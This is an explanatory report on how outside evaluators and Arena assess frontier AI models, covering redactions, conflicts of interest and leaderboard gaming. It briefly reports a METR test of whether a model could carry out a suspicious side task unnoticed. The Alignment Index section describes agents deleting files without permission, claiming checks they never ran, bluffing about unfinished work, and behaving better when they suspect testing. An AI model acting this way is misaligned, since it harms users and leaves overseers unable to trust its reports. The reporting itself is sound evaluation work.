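Some of what an evaluator learns never reaches the developer's report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR about Opus 4.6. In one answer, it disclosed problems with the method of an experiment that tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to do this and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors. METR was able to publish this but did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each such answer in its report.

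Developers then remove what they don't want to publish. For its reviews of Anthropic, METR compared the full and redacted reports and asked four questions:

- What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Did the stated reason fit?
- Did Anthropic's interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest in knowing?
- Did the missing material matter to any of METR's disagreements with the report?

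The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of those four contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. METR thought that publishing the five passages would not have helped the public much, but that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them with little downside. Readers can see where each redaction is and read an outside opinion of it.

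The Frontier Risk Report was less strict. The companies could redact or anonymise any of their non-public information, and METR mentioned these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says the companies removed "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims. Those claims were partly about danger, so the public may have read a weaker case for concern than METR could have made.

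### Publication

In its 2025 and 2026 engagements, METR gave developers different amounts of control over what it published.

| Engagement | Period | Developer's control over METR's text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | August to October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed it before publication and changed nothing |
| Test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Two weeks in November 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it |
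| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Anthropic could veto it; METR reworded one point |
| Frontier Risk Report | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | No right of approval; companies could redact their own information |
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Published 26 June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve it |

The four companies received a draft of the Frontier Risk Report a week before publication. METR told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

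This did not become METR's standard arrangement. A month later, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR wrote about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the teams would look only for confidential information. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

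A developer can also influence a report without having the right to edit it. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the Frontier Risk Report. This dependence was one reason for the silent exit, and it made METR slower to object to redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

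A careful author might drop a weak, marginal claim about anyone, and METR stands by its conclusions. The lack of comparisons is a more serious loss. Readers can't tell from the Frontier Risk Report which of the four companies has the weakest monitoring, so no single company has much reason to be embarrassed by it.

METR needs good relations with developers because they control access to the next unreleased model, which donors can't supply. Money has little to do with it, since in August METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, far more than it spent in all of 2024. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for evaluations, cannot stop the hope of future access from influencing an evaluator's current work.

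One case offers some evidence against this worry. METR publicly rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research in May, and in October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR therefore did not lose its access to Anthropic by criticizing it. But this is only one developer, and developers were under pressure at the time to show that they welcomed scrutiny.

Readers can allow for these limits only if the evaluator describes them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, including reports by developers, and scored how fully they disclosed different kinds of information on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.35 for the evaluator's access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluator was chosen and paid. METR's recent reports disclose much more, which is why so many of the examples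 here come from METR. This openness also makes METR look more constrained than evaluators that don't publish their terms.

### Why developers set limits

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to examine the information privately and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

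METR largely accepts these reasons. It says it is "very reasonable" for developers to check a report for accidental disclosures, because the check lets them share technical details more freely. Anthropic's redactions in 2025 covered how it filtered training data, how it trained models and how one generation differed from the next. METR agreed that competitors would plausibly benefit from knowing this.

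Sharing secrets with evaluators also creates a security risk. METR reported two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information. Still, METR is a small nonprofit that holds secrets from several competing developers, which makes it an attractive target, and each developer has to trust METR's security as well as its own.

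Some testing windows are short because of release schedules. Outside testers can't get the final model until the developer has finished it, and every week of testing after that delays sales and gives rivals time to catch up. METR's solution is to assess a whole company periodically instead of testing each model as it comes out. Assessors can then take longer without delaying a release, but a new model may be in use for months before the next assessment.

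Protecting trade secrets justifies removing particular facts, and security justifies restricting who sees them, but neither justifies a right to block a conclusion that reveals nothing confidential. METR defends the broader rights by saying that it was still trying out these arrangements and wanted to develop the content of outside evaluations without the added friction of a formal oversight relationship.

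### METR's principles for working with developers

METR takes no money from AI companies, discloses conflicts of interest, and tells readers when a developer has reviewed its text before publication. It put this notice at the top of its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only in an appendix to its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports. METR wants developers to be limited to redactions in these reviews, with no general veto, and wants to be able to tell readers when something has been redacted.

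METR also requires its staff to base any comments about a developer on public information. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no developer is close to a certain capability, because listeners could infer what METR has seen in private.

METR wants periodic assessments of how every developer uses AI internally, with clearer standards for what developers must disclose to the assessor and the public. Several of these principles are still aims. METR called for an end to general vetoes in March but accepted OpenAI's right of approval in June.

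Other evaluators have since asked for more. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which had more than 100 signatories in September, demands that evaluators working inside developers keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, their access and the broader terms of the evaluation. A month later, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

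## How do companies that supply human ratings make money from evaluation?

Human-rating platforms collect people's judgments of AI answers and sell the results to developers. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. On its website, anyone can ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Arena doesn't pay the voters. It publishes a free ranking based on their votes and charges developers for private analysis of how people judged their models.

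METR depends on developers for access, whereas Arena depends on some of the companies it ranks for its revenue.

### From a Berkeley side project to a $3.1 billion company

Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang launched Chatbot Arena at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Contrary Research describes it as a side project by two doctoral students, who worked closely with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks. Grants and donations funded the project at first, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*.

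Developers were using Arena well before it had anything to sell. By April 2025, when its founders turned the project into a company, it had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models and evaluated more than 400 public ones. *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile by the analyst firm Sacra, puts its revenue over its first two and a half years at zero. In September 2025 it introduced a paid service called AI Evaluations.

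Revenue then grew very quickly. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports annualised revenue, which projects a recent period's sales over a full year, of $30 million in December and $100 million by June. Investors raised their valuation of the company at each round:

| Funding round | Amount raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
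| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | None |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | More than $100 million |

The May figures come from Sacra. Cooley, Arena's law firm, confirms the January figures in *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) gives the October figures.

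The October valuation is up to 31 times annual revenue, so the investors must expect sales to grow much more. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, which led the October round together, have also invested in companies in the ranking. Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in March 2025, and Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI. There is no sign that either firm has tried to influence the ranking, and their interests in Anthropic and OpenAI would conflict. Still, a ban on evaluators owning shares in the companies they evaluate would not cover the evaluators' own investors, just as it would not cover a nonprofit's donors.

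### What a customer buys

In a standard comparison, which Arena calls a battle, the user types a prompt and two models answer it. The website reveals the models' names only after the vote, so voters can't simply choose a favourite brand. Sacra notes that when the task is to build an app or a website, users can try both results before voting. Votes based on trying the results are better evidence than votes based on a quick look at the code.

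Arena converts the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking contestants from paired comparisons. If two models have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the first beats the second is 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 50 points gives 57%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%, so a model can rank clearly above another and still lose more than a third of their direct comparisons.

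AI Evaluations uses the same system to evaluate a customer's own models, including unreleased ones. At launch, LMArena promised detailed evaluations, "representative samples" of the feedback data for customers to audit the results, and committed delivery times. According to The Next Web, Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that customers pay for what they use, so the revenue does not recur like subscription income. Sacra reports that developers buy evaluation campaigns and that the price depends on volume, such as the number of battles.

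Arena saves most on labour, because voters supply both the test questions and the judgments in exchange for free use of the models. In June, Angelopoulos wrote in *$100M in eight months* that Arena had more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors. The models' answers still cost money, and The Information reported that Arena would spend part of the January investment on computing power to run the models it evaluates for customers.

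### Companies that pay their raters

Angelopoulos says Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor. These three companies recruit people to write and grade answers, which developers use mainly in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Scale built a managed workforce that it pays by the task. Mercor charges developers $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates, according to Sacra. Arena has a small share of this market. The Next Web puts Mercor's annualised revenue at more than $1 billion.

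A company that pays its raters can choose them for their expertise. A hospital doctor, for example, can spot a dangerous dosage that an ordinary visitor to Arena's website would miss. But paid raters follow the customer's instructions and often judge answers to questions written for the purpose, whereas Arena's users mostly ask about things they want to know or do.

All three companies also publish benchmarks that rank their own customers' models. Scale runs leaderboards called SEAL, Surge ranks models on their writing, and Mercor's APEX-Agents tests them on tasks from banking, consulting and law. Other companies can adopt these benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a version of APEX-Agents among its evaluations.

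For a company that sells training data, a benchmark is also advertising. If the best model fails half of a set of legal tasks, every developer has a reason to buy more work from lawyers. The company therefore has an interest in hard tests and low scores, whereas people usually worry that an evaluator will flatter its customers. But if the company also sells training data that resembles its test, customers' scores can rise faster than their models' usefulness at legal work, which makes the data look good.

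Scale's experience in 2025 is the best evidence of how customers react when such a supplier loses its independence. In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had expected to spend about $200 million with it that year but now planned to cut ties. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale, though it said it had started before the deal. In July, Scale laid off 14% of its staff.

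Developers mainly feared that their secrets would leak. The tasks a developer orders show what it is trying to teach its next model, and Google did not want Meta to find out. A security breach also complicated Mercor's relationship with Meta and other important clients. These cases show that developers will leave a supplier quickly when its conduct could hurt them, but not that they would leave because its public ranking slightly favored its customers. A developer that gains from such a ranking has no reason to complain, and most of the people it misleads don't pay for it.

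### More testing means more revenue

Arena's customers pay by volume, which gives it an incentive to do more work, so it may sell customers more evaluation than they need. An accountant on a fixed fee has the opposite incentive, because doing less work raises their hourly earnings.

Some of the extra votes are useful. The uncertainty in a score shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes about four times as many votes. A developer choosing between two nearly equal versions of a model may need many votes. Unlike a driver with a broken car, it can also check the error margins and decide for itself whether another round is worth the money.

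Arena earns more when a developer tests ten versions of a model than when it tests one, whether or not the public learns anything from the other nine. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, alleged that a developer may also gain an advantage in the ranking by testing many versions and releasing the one that voters like best.

Private tests also use votes that could have gone to public models. LMArena has promised customers delivery by a certain date, so it has to show their unreleased models to enough users in time. In response, it has committed to always giving a "sizable portion" of the sampling to publicly available and open-source models, but it doesn't specify how much. It could easily state a minimum share, which outsiders could compare, at least roughly, with the published vote counts.

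### Customers who are also contestants

The Information names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers for whom Arena runs evaluations. All four make models that compete in Arena's public ranking. Arena also sells to businesses that only use AI, and attracting more of them would make it less dependent on developers. But the few companies that train frontier models have by far the most reason to test successive versions.

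Payment by use makes this dependence riskier. A customer that pays for each campaign can punish a supplier by not ordering the next one, rather than having to wait for an annual contract to expire, and it doesn't need to give a reason or make a threat. Arena's staff would know this when deciding, say, how to treat a customer's disputed result.

Those decisions come up often, because a ranking involves many choices that voters never see. On 30 September 2026 Arena changed its score for steerability, which describes how well an AI agent responds to correction. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that the old score was based only on whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. An agent that made no mistakes therefore earned nothing, and one that made many had more chances to pass. The new score counts every turn that Arena can judge. Arena noted that the newest frontier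 models need correcting less often, which the old score did not reward.

The change looks justified, though it presumably also helped the companies most likely to be Arena's customers. Two weeks later Arena redefined its score for command-line errors, and many models changed position. Nothing suggests that customers asked for either change, and Arena published its reasons for both. But a good-faith correction and a favour to a customer could produce the same ranking, so a reader has to judge each decision by the quality of the explanation.

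Other platforms have the same problem. Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest* describes a separate company, Design Arena, whose main paying customers are the developers it ranks.

### Data that teaches the test

Arena's defenders point out that nobody can memorise its questions in advance, because users write new ones every day. This is an advantage over a fixed list of questions, which can leak into developers' training data, but developers can still learn what kind of answer wins.

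The company gives paying customers samples of feedback on their models. It has also released large sets of conversations and votes to the public, and run a contest on the data-science website Kaggle to predict which answer people would prefer. Sacra's *Arena incentives degrade ecological validity* argues that these help developers learn the scoring function as well as what users need.

In October 2026, Arena described training image generators on 5 million of its own votes, combined with explicit scoring criteria. The method lifted one model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's live text-to-image ranking.

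People voted for the trained model's pictures without knowing which model had made them, so in that sense the pictures were better. For images, which are largely meant to please the viewer, that may be all a customer wants. But in medicine or law, a model can please people more without becoming more correct. A high score is then weaker evidence of the model's quality than it was before the training, and the vote totals alone can't show how much weaker.

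Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this into a simple economic model. They treat a benchmark as a collection of items and give each item a discriminating power, meaning how well it separates good models from slightly worse ones:

*d* = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here θ is the item's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the best current models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because an item that every model passes or every model fails doesn't help to tell models apart. *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much developers have seen the item or optimised for its format and scoring. At *z* = 1 the item is useless, whatever its difficulty.

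Arena's fresh questions keep one source of *z* low, but its data releases and customer reports raise another. The difficulty term is also a problem, because many everyday requests are now easy for every leading model. When both answers are correct, a voter has little to judge except tone, length and layout. Arena has studied this by comparing models on "general" and "expert" prompts. Expert prompts should separate the best models more sharply, but fewer visitors can write or judge them.

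The same paper explains why a private company may not spend enough on fixing such problems. A benchmark's producer can collect from its customers only a fraction of what better measurement is worth to society. It therefore stops spending when another dollar would bring in less than a dollar of revenue, even if that dollar would still be worth more than a dollar to society. Arena fits this description fairly well because journalists, governments and competing developers all use its public ranking for free. Esposito and Zhang draw part of their evidence from micro1, a platform that sells expert labour and would benefit from the increased spending on expert evaluation that they call for. However, their argument about why companies spend too little does not depend on micro1's data.

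### Votes for answers people like

A vote records which answer someone preferred. For a birthday message, there is not much else to measure. But someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may not know enough to tell whether the confident answer or the cautious one is right. Such answers are credence goods, meaning that users can't judge their quality even after receiving them, so voters have to go by tone and style.

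A voter might miss a model's failure to object to a nonsensical question. BullshitBench, which Peter Gostev described on Arena's website in March 2026, asks models questions with nonsensical premises and counts how often they object. The rate of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91% across more than 80 models. A person who sincerely believes the premise might well prefer a detailed answer to being told that the question makes no sense.

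Safety can conflict with popularity in a similar way. When a model declines to help with something dangerous, the person asking sees it as having failed the task. A developer that cared only about votes would therefore have a reason to make its model more compliant.

Arena has tried to correct some of these weaknesses. In May 2026 it found two biases in votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model they had already been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical model so that neither should affect the scores. In July it introduced a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference.

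Corrections like these work when the bias leaves a pattern in the votes. Arena can detect a preference for the left-hand side because it knows which answer was on the left. But if most voters were wrong about a drug interaction, Arena couldn't tell from the votes alone. It would have to check the answers against another source, such as an expert or a reliable database, and both cost more than free votes.

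### Why Arena needs people to trust the ranking

LMArena responds to the conflict of interest by presenting neutrality as part of what it sells. When it launched the paid service, it called its signal "uniquely trustworthy" and said leading developers were turning to it for that reason. It promised to evaluate every public model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". If people believed that Arena's rankings were for sale, a high rank would no longer impress anyone, and developers would stop mentioning it in their announcements. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* likewise argues that the business works only if buyers believe that nobody can buy a place on the public leaderboard.

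This strong incentive probably rules out crude favouritism, since many people have an interest in exposing it, starting with the developers who would lose places. The company has also published the full history of its leaderboards and Arena-Rank, the software that computes its rankings, so a statistician can examine the method and look for odd movements.

Reputation is a weaker protection against bias that outsiders can't detect. The ranking software takes votes as its input, so its users can't tell from it how often Arena showed each model, which opponents the model faced, or how many unreleased versions the developer tried first. A small advantage at any of these stages could last for a long time without hurting anyone's reputation.

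Developers also want the private analysis they pay for to be accurate, because they use it to decide which version to release, but each would prefer a flattering result in the public ranking. Arena's commercial success is therefore decent evidence that its private tests are useful, but much weaker evidence that its public ranking is fair.

If the ranking became less trusted, many voters would presumably keep visiting, because they come for free access to expensive models. Readers unhappy with the ranking have few alternatives, since Yupp, the only similar start-up, closed in March.

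TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, a podcast interview with Arena's founders, raises the question of whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest. It is one in the ordinary sense, since Arena could gain financially by pleasing the companies it judges. Showing whether the conflict has changed any results would require evidence from the rankings themselves.

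### The Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, alongside its funding round, Arena released a different kind of ranking, the Alignment Index. It compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which people used AI agents for their own tasks.

The index counts failures, including unauthorised actions (such as deleting files without permission), false attribution and deceptive completion (such as claiming to have run checks that were never run), according to Arena's changelog. Arena found such failures even in frontier models, though newer generations did better. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. OpenAI and xAI, which make two of these models, are Arena customers, but one would expect to see both companies near the top anyway.

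In June, Arena began ranking agents on a leaderboard called Agent Arena. It assigns each session a model at random, records what happens, and estimates how much better or worse the outcome was than with an average model. Without random assignment, users might give their hardest jobs to the models they trust most, which would make those models look worse. The original leaderboard combined five signals, including whether the user approved the result and whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist. Arena also noticed agents presenting incomplete work as complete, which it called "bluffing".

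A model may behave better if it suspects that its safety is being tested. Real sessions give it fewer clues than laboratory tests do, because the user is trying to get work done. They also show which failures are common in ordinary use. They are much weaker evidence of how a model would behave if someone deliberately tried to misuse it, or if it had access to a developer's internal systems, a situation METR studied for its Frontier Risk Report.

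Judging alignment failures is also harder than counting votes. To decide whether a deletion was unauthorised, someone has to read the user's instructions and work out what they allowed. Reading 90,000 sessions by hand would be very expensive. For command-line errors in Agent Arena, Arena uses a language model to examine the purpose and outcome of each command. Such judges need to be used carefully, because Arena reported in September that language models prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. A judge made by one of the ranked developers might similarly favour that company's agents, although preferring its own answers is not quite the same as overlooking an agent's failures.

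Even a small error rate in the judge could distort the counts of rare failures. The index has about 3,300 sessions per model on average. If a model does something seriously wrong in one session out of 1,000, and the judge wrongly reports a failure in one out of 200, the judge would report about 16 false cases for that model and at most three or four real ones. Most of the difference between two good models could then come from the judge's mistakes. The problem would be much smaller for more frequent failures, such as exaggerated claims of finished work.

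Outsiders can follow some of the process. Arena publishes definitions of its Agent Arena signals, logs changes to them, and has promised to release recalculated scores when the definitions change. But to check whether a particular agent misbehaved, a researcher needs to see the session, including the user's instructions, the agent's commands and the judge's verdict. Arena has a good reason not to publish all of this, because users may have uploaded confidential files for jobs such as financial analysis and software engineering.

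Researchers could estimate the judge's error rate from a random sample of sessions, if Arena removed private details or let a few researchers read the sessions under a confidentiality agreement. The company already offers paying customers representative samples of feedback data so that they can audit their evaluations. A similar sample for the Alignment Index would let independent researchers check the judge's verdicts.

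## Can developers climb a human-preference leaderboard without a better model?

Developers can climb a ranking like Arena's without making a model more capable. The best-known method is to test many versions privately and publish the one that scores highest, but luck alone adds only a few points. A developer can gain more by finding out what voters like and releasing a model that provides it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case against Arena, and Arena disputed much of it. Part of the dispute is about how far a score can be off by chance, which depends on how Arena calculates scores.

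### How votes become scores

Arena's Bradley–Terry formula, given earlier, turns the gap between two models' scores into the chance that one beats the other. Suppose three models score 1,500, 1,470 and 1,400. The first should beat the second in 54% of votes, and the second should beat the third in 60%. The first should beat the third in 64%, even if voters have never compared the two. Arena needs to infer results this way because it ranks hundreds of models and cannot collect many votes on every pair.

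Arena's software finds the scores that make the actual votes most likely. A win against a strong opponent therefore raises a model's score more than a win against a weak one. Only the differences between scores matter, so Arena has to fix one score arbitrarily. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Arena set Mixtral-8x7B at 1,114 and counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

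Giving each model a single score is a simplification. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), Bakshi, Bose and colleagues examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts. Near-copies differ in only a few details, so those details decide the vote. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the correction matters more to a developer comparing its new version with its old one than to the public.

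Chance is a bigger problem. Singh and colleagues calculate that after *n* votes against evenly matched opponents, a score's standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is about 347/√*n* points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

These errors matter because the models are close together. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model on Arena was expected to beat the 20th in only 58% of votes. By the formula, that is a lead of 56 points, or about three points per place, so an error of 11 points could easily move a model several places. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst places consistent with the models' margins of error.

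### What the luckiest of ten variants gains

Suppose a developer privately tests ten variants that voters like equally, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the top variant's score will be about 15 points too high. It will appear to win 52% of votes against a model that is its equal.

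No user would notice such a small difference in quality, but it is enough to move a model about five places near the top of the ranking, where places are three points apart.

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score can use that noise to rank above those four models.

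The two sides disagree more about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues' simulation became known for a gain of about 100 points from ten variants. Their paper still has that figure in a summary, but its main text and appendix give about 50 points from twenty variants. Arena objected that the result came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. Arena calculates that a developer testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points.

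For 50 identical variants, the formula in Singh and colleagues' appendix gives a gain of 18 points from luck. The formula uses an approximation that overestimates the gain, and the exact expected value is about 14. Arena is therefore broadly right about luck, which adds between 10 and 20 points in realistic cases and adds less as votes accumulate.

Voters do like some real variants more than others, though, and the developer can choose the one they like best. Suppose the ten variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as Singh and colleagues do in an illustration. The variant with the highest measured score will then be about 34 points above the average variant. About 7 of those points are luck, and the other 27 are a real difference in how much voters like it.

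Singh and colleagues call the whole gain selection bias and say it never vanishes. This is misleading, because the 27 points accurately measure voters' preferences. Arena says it is good to help developers find their best models. The benefit to users depends on whether the variant voters prefer is also the most useful. Testing many variants is also unfair to developers that cannot test as many.

### Was the competition fair?

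Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks, and a ninth worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which also has ranked models. The authors disclose Cohere's submissions and explain that they began investigating after Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models too rarely. They had a motive to find fault, but as participants they also had data that most outsiders could not get.

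"The Leaderboard Illusion" looked for private variants by collecting 5,864 battles on Arena with an automated browser from January to March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. It counted 27 variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard. Including the leaderboard for models that read images brought Meta's total to 43. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their makers, and 14 others gave no usable answer. But Arena did not challenge the figure for Meta in its reply, and it openly permits such tests.

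Singh and colleagues inferred that only a few preferred developers knew they could test several variants at once, partly because they found no private models from academic laboratories. Arena says its rules have been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its system could handle. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Deliberate favouritism therefore looks doubtful, and their paper does not show that Arena turned anyone away. But Arena promised to state explicitly that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests it had not done so before, and smaller developers may well have missed the opportunity.

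The dispute over data is mostly about definitions. Each battle sends a user's question to two developers, who can learn from it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. Arena objected that open models received 40.9%, not 8.8%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for "open-weight" models, which anyone can download but under more restrictive licences. The two categories add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

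Arena also showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in about 34% of sampled battles, whereas no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. These figures exaggerate the usual gap. Each comes from a single day with 100 to 152 sampled battles, and picking the highest of many noisy daily counts overstates how often a model usually appears, just as picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates its quality. OpenAI's peak also came just after GPT-4.5 was released. Arena confirms that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because users prefer them. This undisputed inequality gives large developers more data, even if it does not bias their scores.

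Singh and colleagues were largely right about removals. In March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models took part in ten or fewer battles on average, but Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The removals affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of the others, a smaller difference than the paper's emphasis suggests. Removals can still distort the ranking, because users' questions change and a retired model keeps the score it earned on old ones. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final order. Nobody has measured how much removals changed Arena's actual ranking. Arena promised to mark retired models and now keeps a public list.

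### Training on Arena's data

Singh and colleagues also tested whether Arena's data could help a developer train for the ranking. They trained three versions of a small Cohere model, identical except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users.

The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the version with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, respectively. Training on Arena data therefore made the model much better at answering Arena-style questions but did not improve its general knowledge.

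Arena pointed out that a language model, not people, had judged these answers, so the result was not direct evidence about its live ranking. Singh and colleagues defend the test by citing a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and Arena's human rankings. But a test's scores can match human votes across ordinary models and stop matching them once developers train for the test. The experiment does not show how many places a developer would gain on Arena itself.

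Arena has since provided better evidence that such training can work. Training on its votes moved an image generator up to second place on its live image ranking in October 2026, as described earlier. Text models may respond differently, but developers now have a public example of the method.

Users also repeat questions, which weakens the protection that fresh questions are supposed to give. In a sample of 197,217 conversations, Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. A developer that tests many private variants sees more of these questions in advance.

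### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta announced its model Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score of 1,417, which ranked second. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", but Meta released a different version to the public. That version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. That version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, and often used emoji. When Arena adjusted for length and formatting, the model still ranked fifth, down from second, so those features probably explain only part of its advantage over the released version.

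In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Arena's rules were partly to blame. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name.

Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that Meta had trained on test sets and blamed the model's uneven quality elsewhere on early technical problems. Neither point explains why Meta advertised the score of a model it had not released. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results were "fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

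Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows whether the experimental version was the highest scorer among Meta's 27 private variants. Either way, Meta gained much more from submitting a model that suited voters than it could have gained from luck.

### What Arena's current rules fix

Arena now requires listed models to be publicly available. A developer can get a score up to two weeks before release, but it must announce the early access publicly and confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test the public version. These rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), would forbid what Meta did.

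They also change how Arena treats private tests. The table compares them with the rules that LMArena (2025) adopted a month after *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

| | May 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private variants | Several allowed, if Arena has capacity | Several allowed, if Arena has capacity |
| Scores with a warning label | Only if the developer tested more than ten variants in parallel | Any model that Arena tested before release |
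| Arena removes the label | After 2,000 fresh votes | After "enough" fresh votes |
| Data the developer receives | Up to 20% of the votes | Conversation data, with no stated limit |

The new label is better because it covers a developer that tests nine variants as well as one that tests eleven. But outsiders could check the number in the old rule, while "enough" has no fixed meaning.

A variant that scored 15 points too high by luck in its private test should return to its true score with new votes, because the luck doesn't carry over. Hays and colleagues confirm that developers gain nothing from chance in private tests if Arena leaves the private votes out of the public score.

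Arena does not state in its policy that it leaves out the old votes. If it combines them with twice as many new votes, a third of the error remains, or 5 of the 15 points. Arena also shows the score on the leaderboard while it is still preliminary, so a developer can advertise a lucky score at launch, when most people are paying attention, and few will return to see the correction.

In the example with ten different variants, fresh votes remove about 7 of the 34 points. The other 27 remain because the developer has found the variant that voters prefer, and new voters will probably prefer it too. The rules do not limit the number of private tests, and a developer can still withdraw a variant without publishing its score. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Publishing the number of variants tested would at least let readers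 judge how hard a developer had searched.

A developer may also choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and the policy sets no conditions on it. A developer could presumably use the prompt to get livelier answers on Arena than its customers normally get, without submitting a different model.

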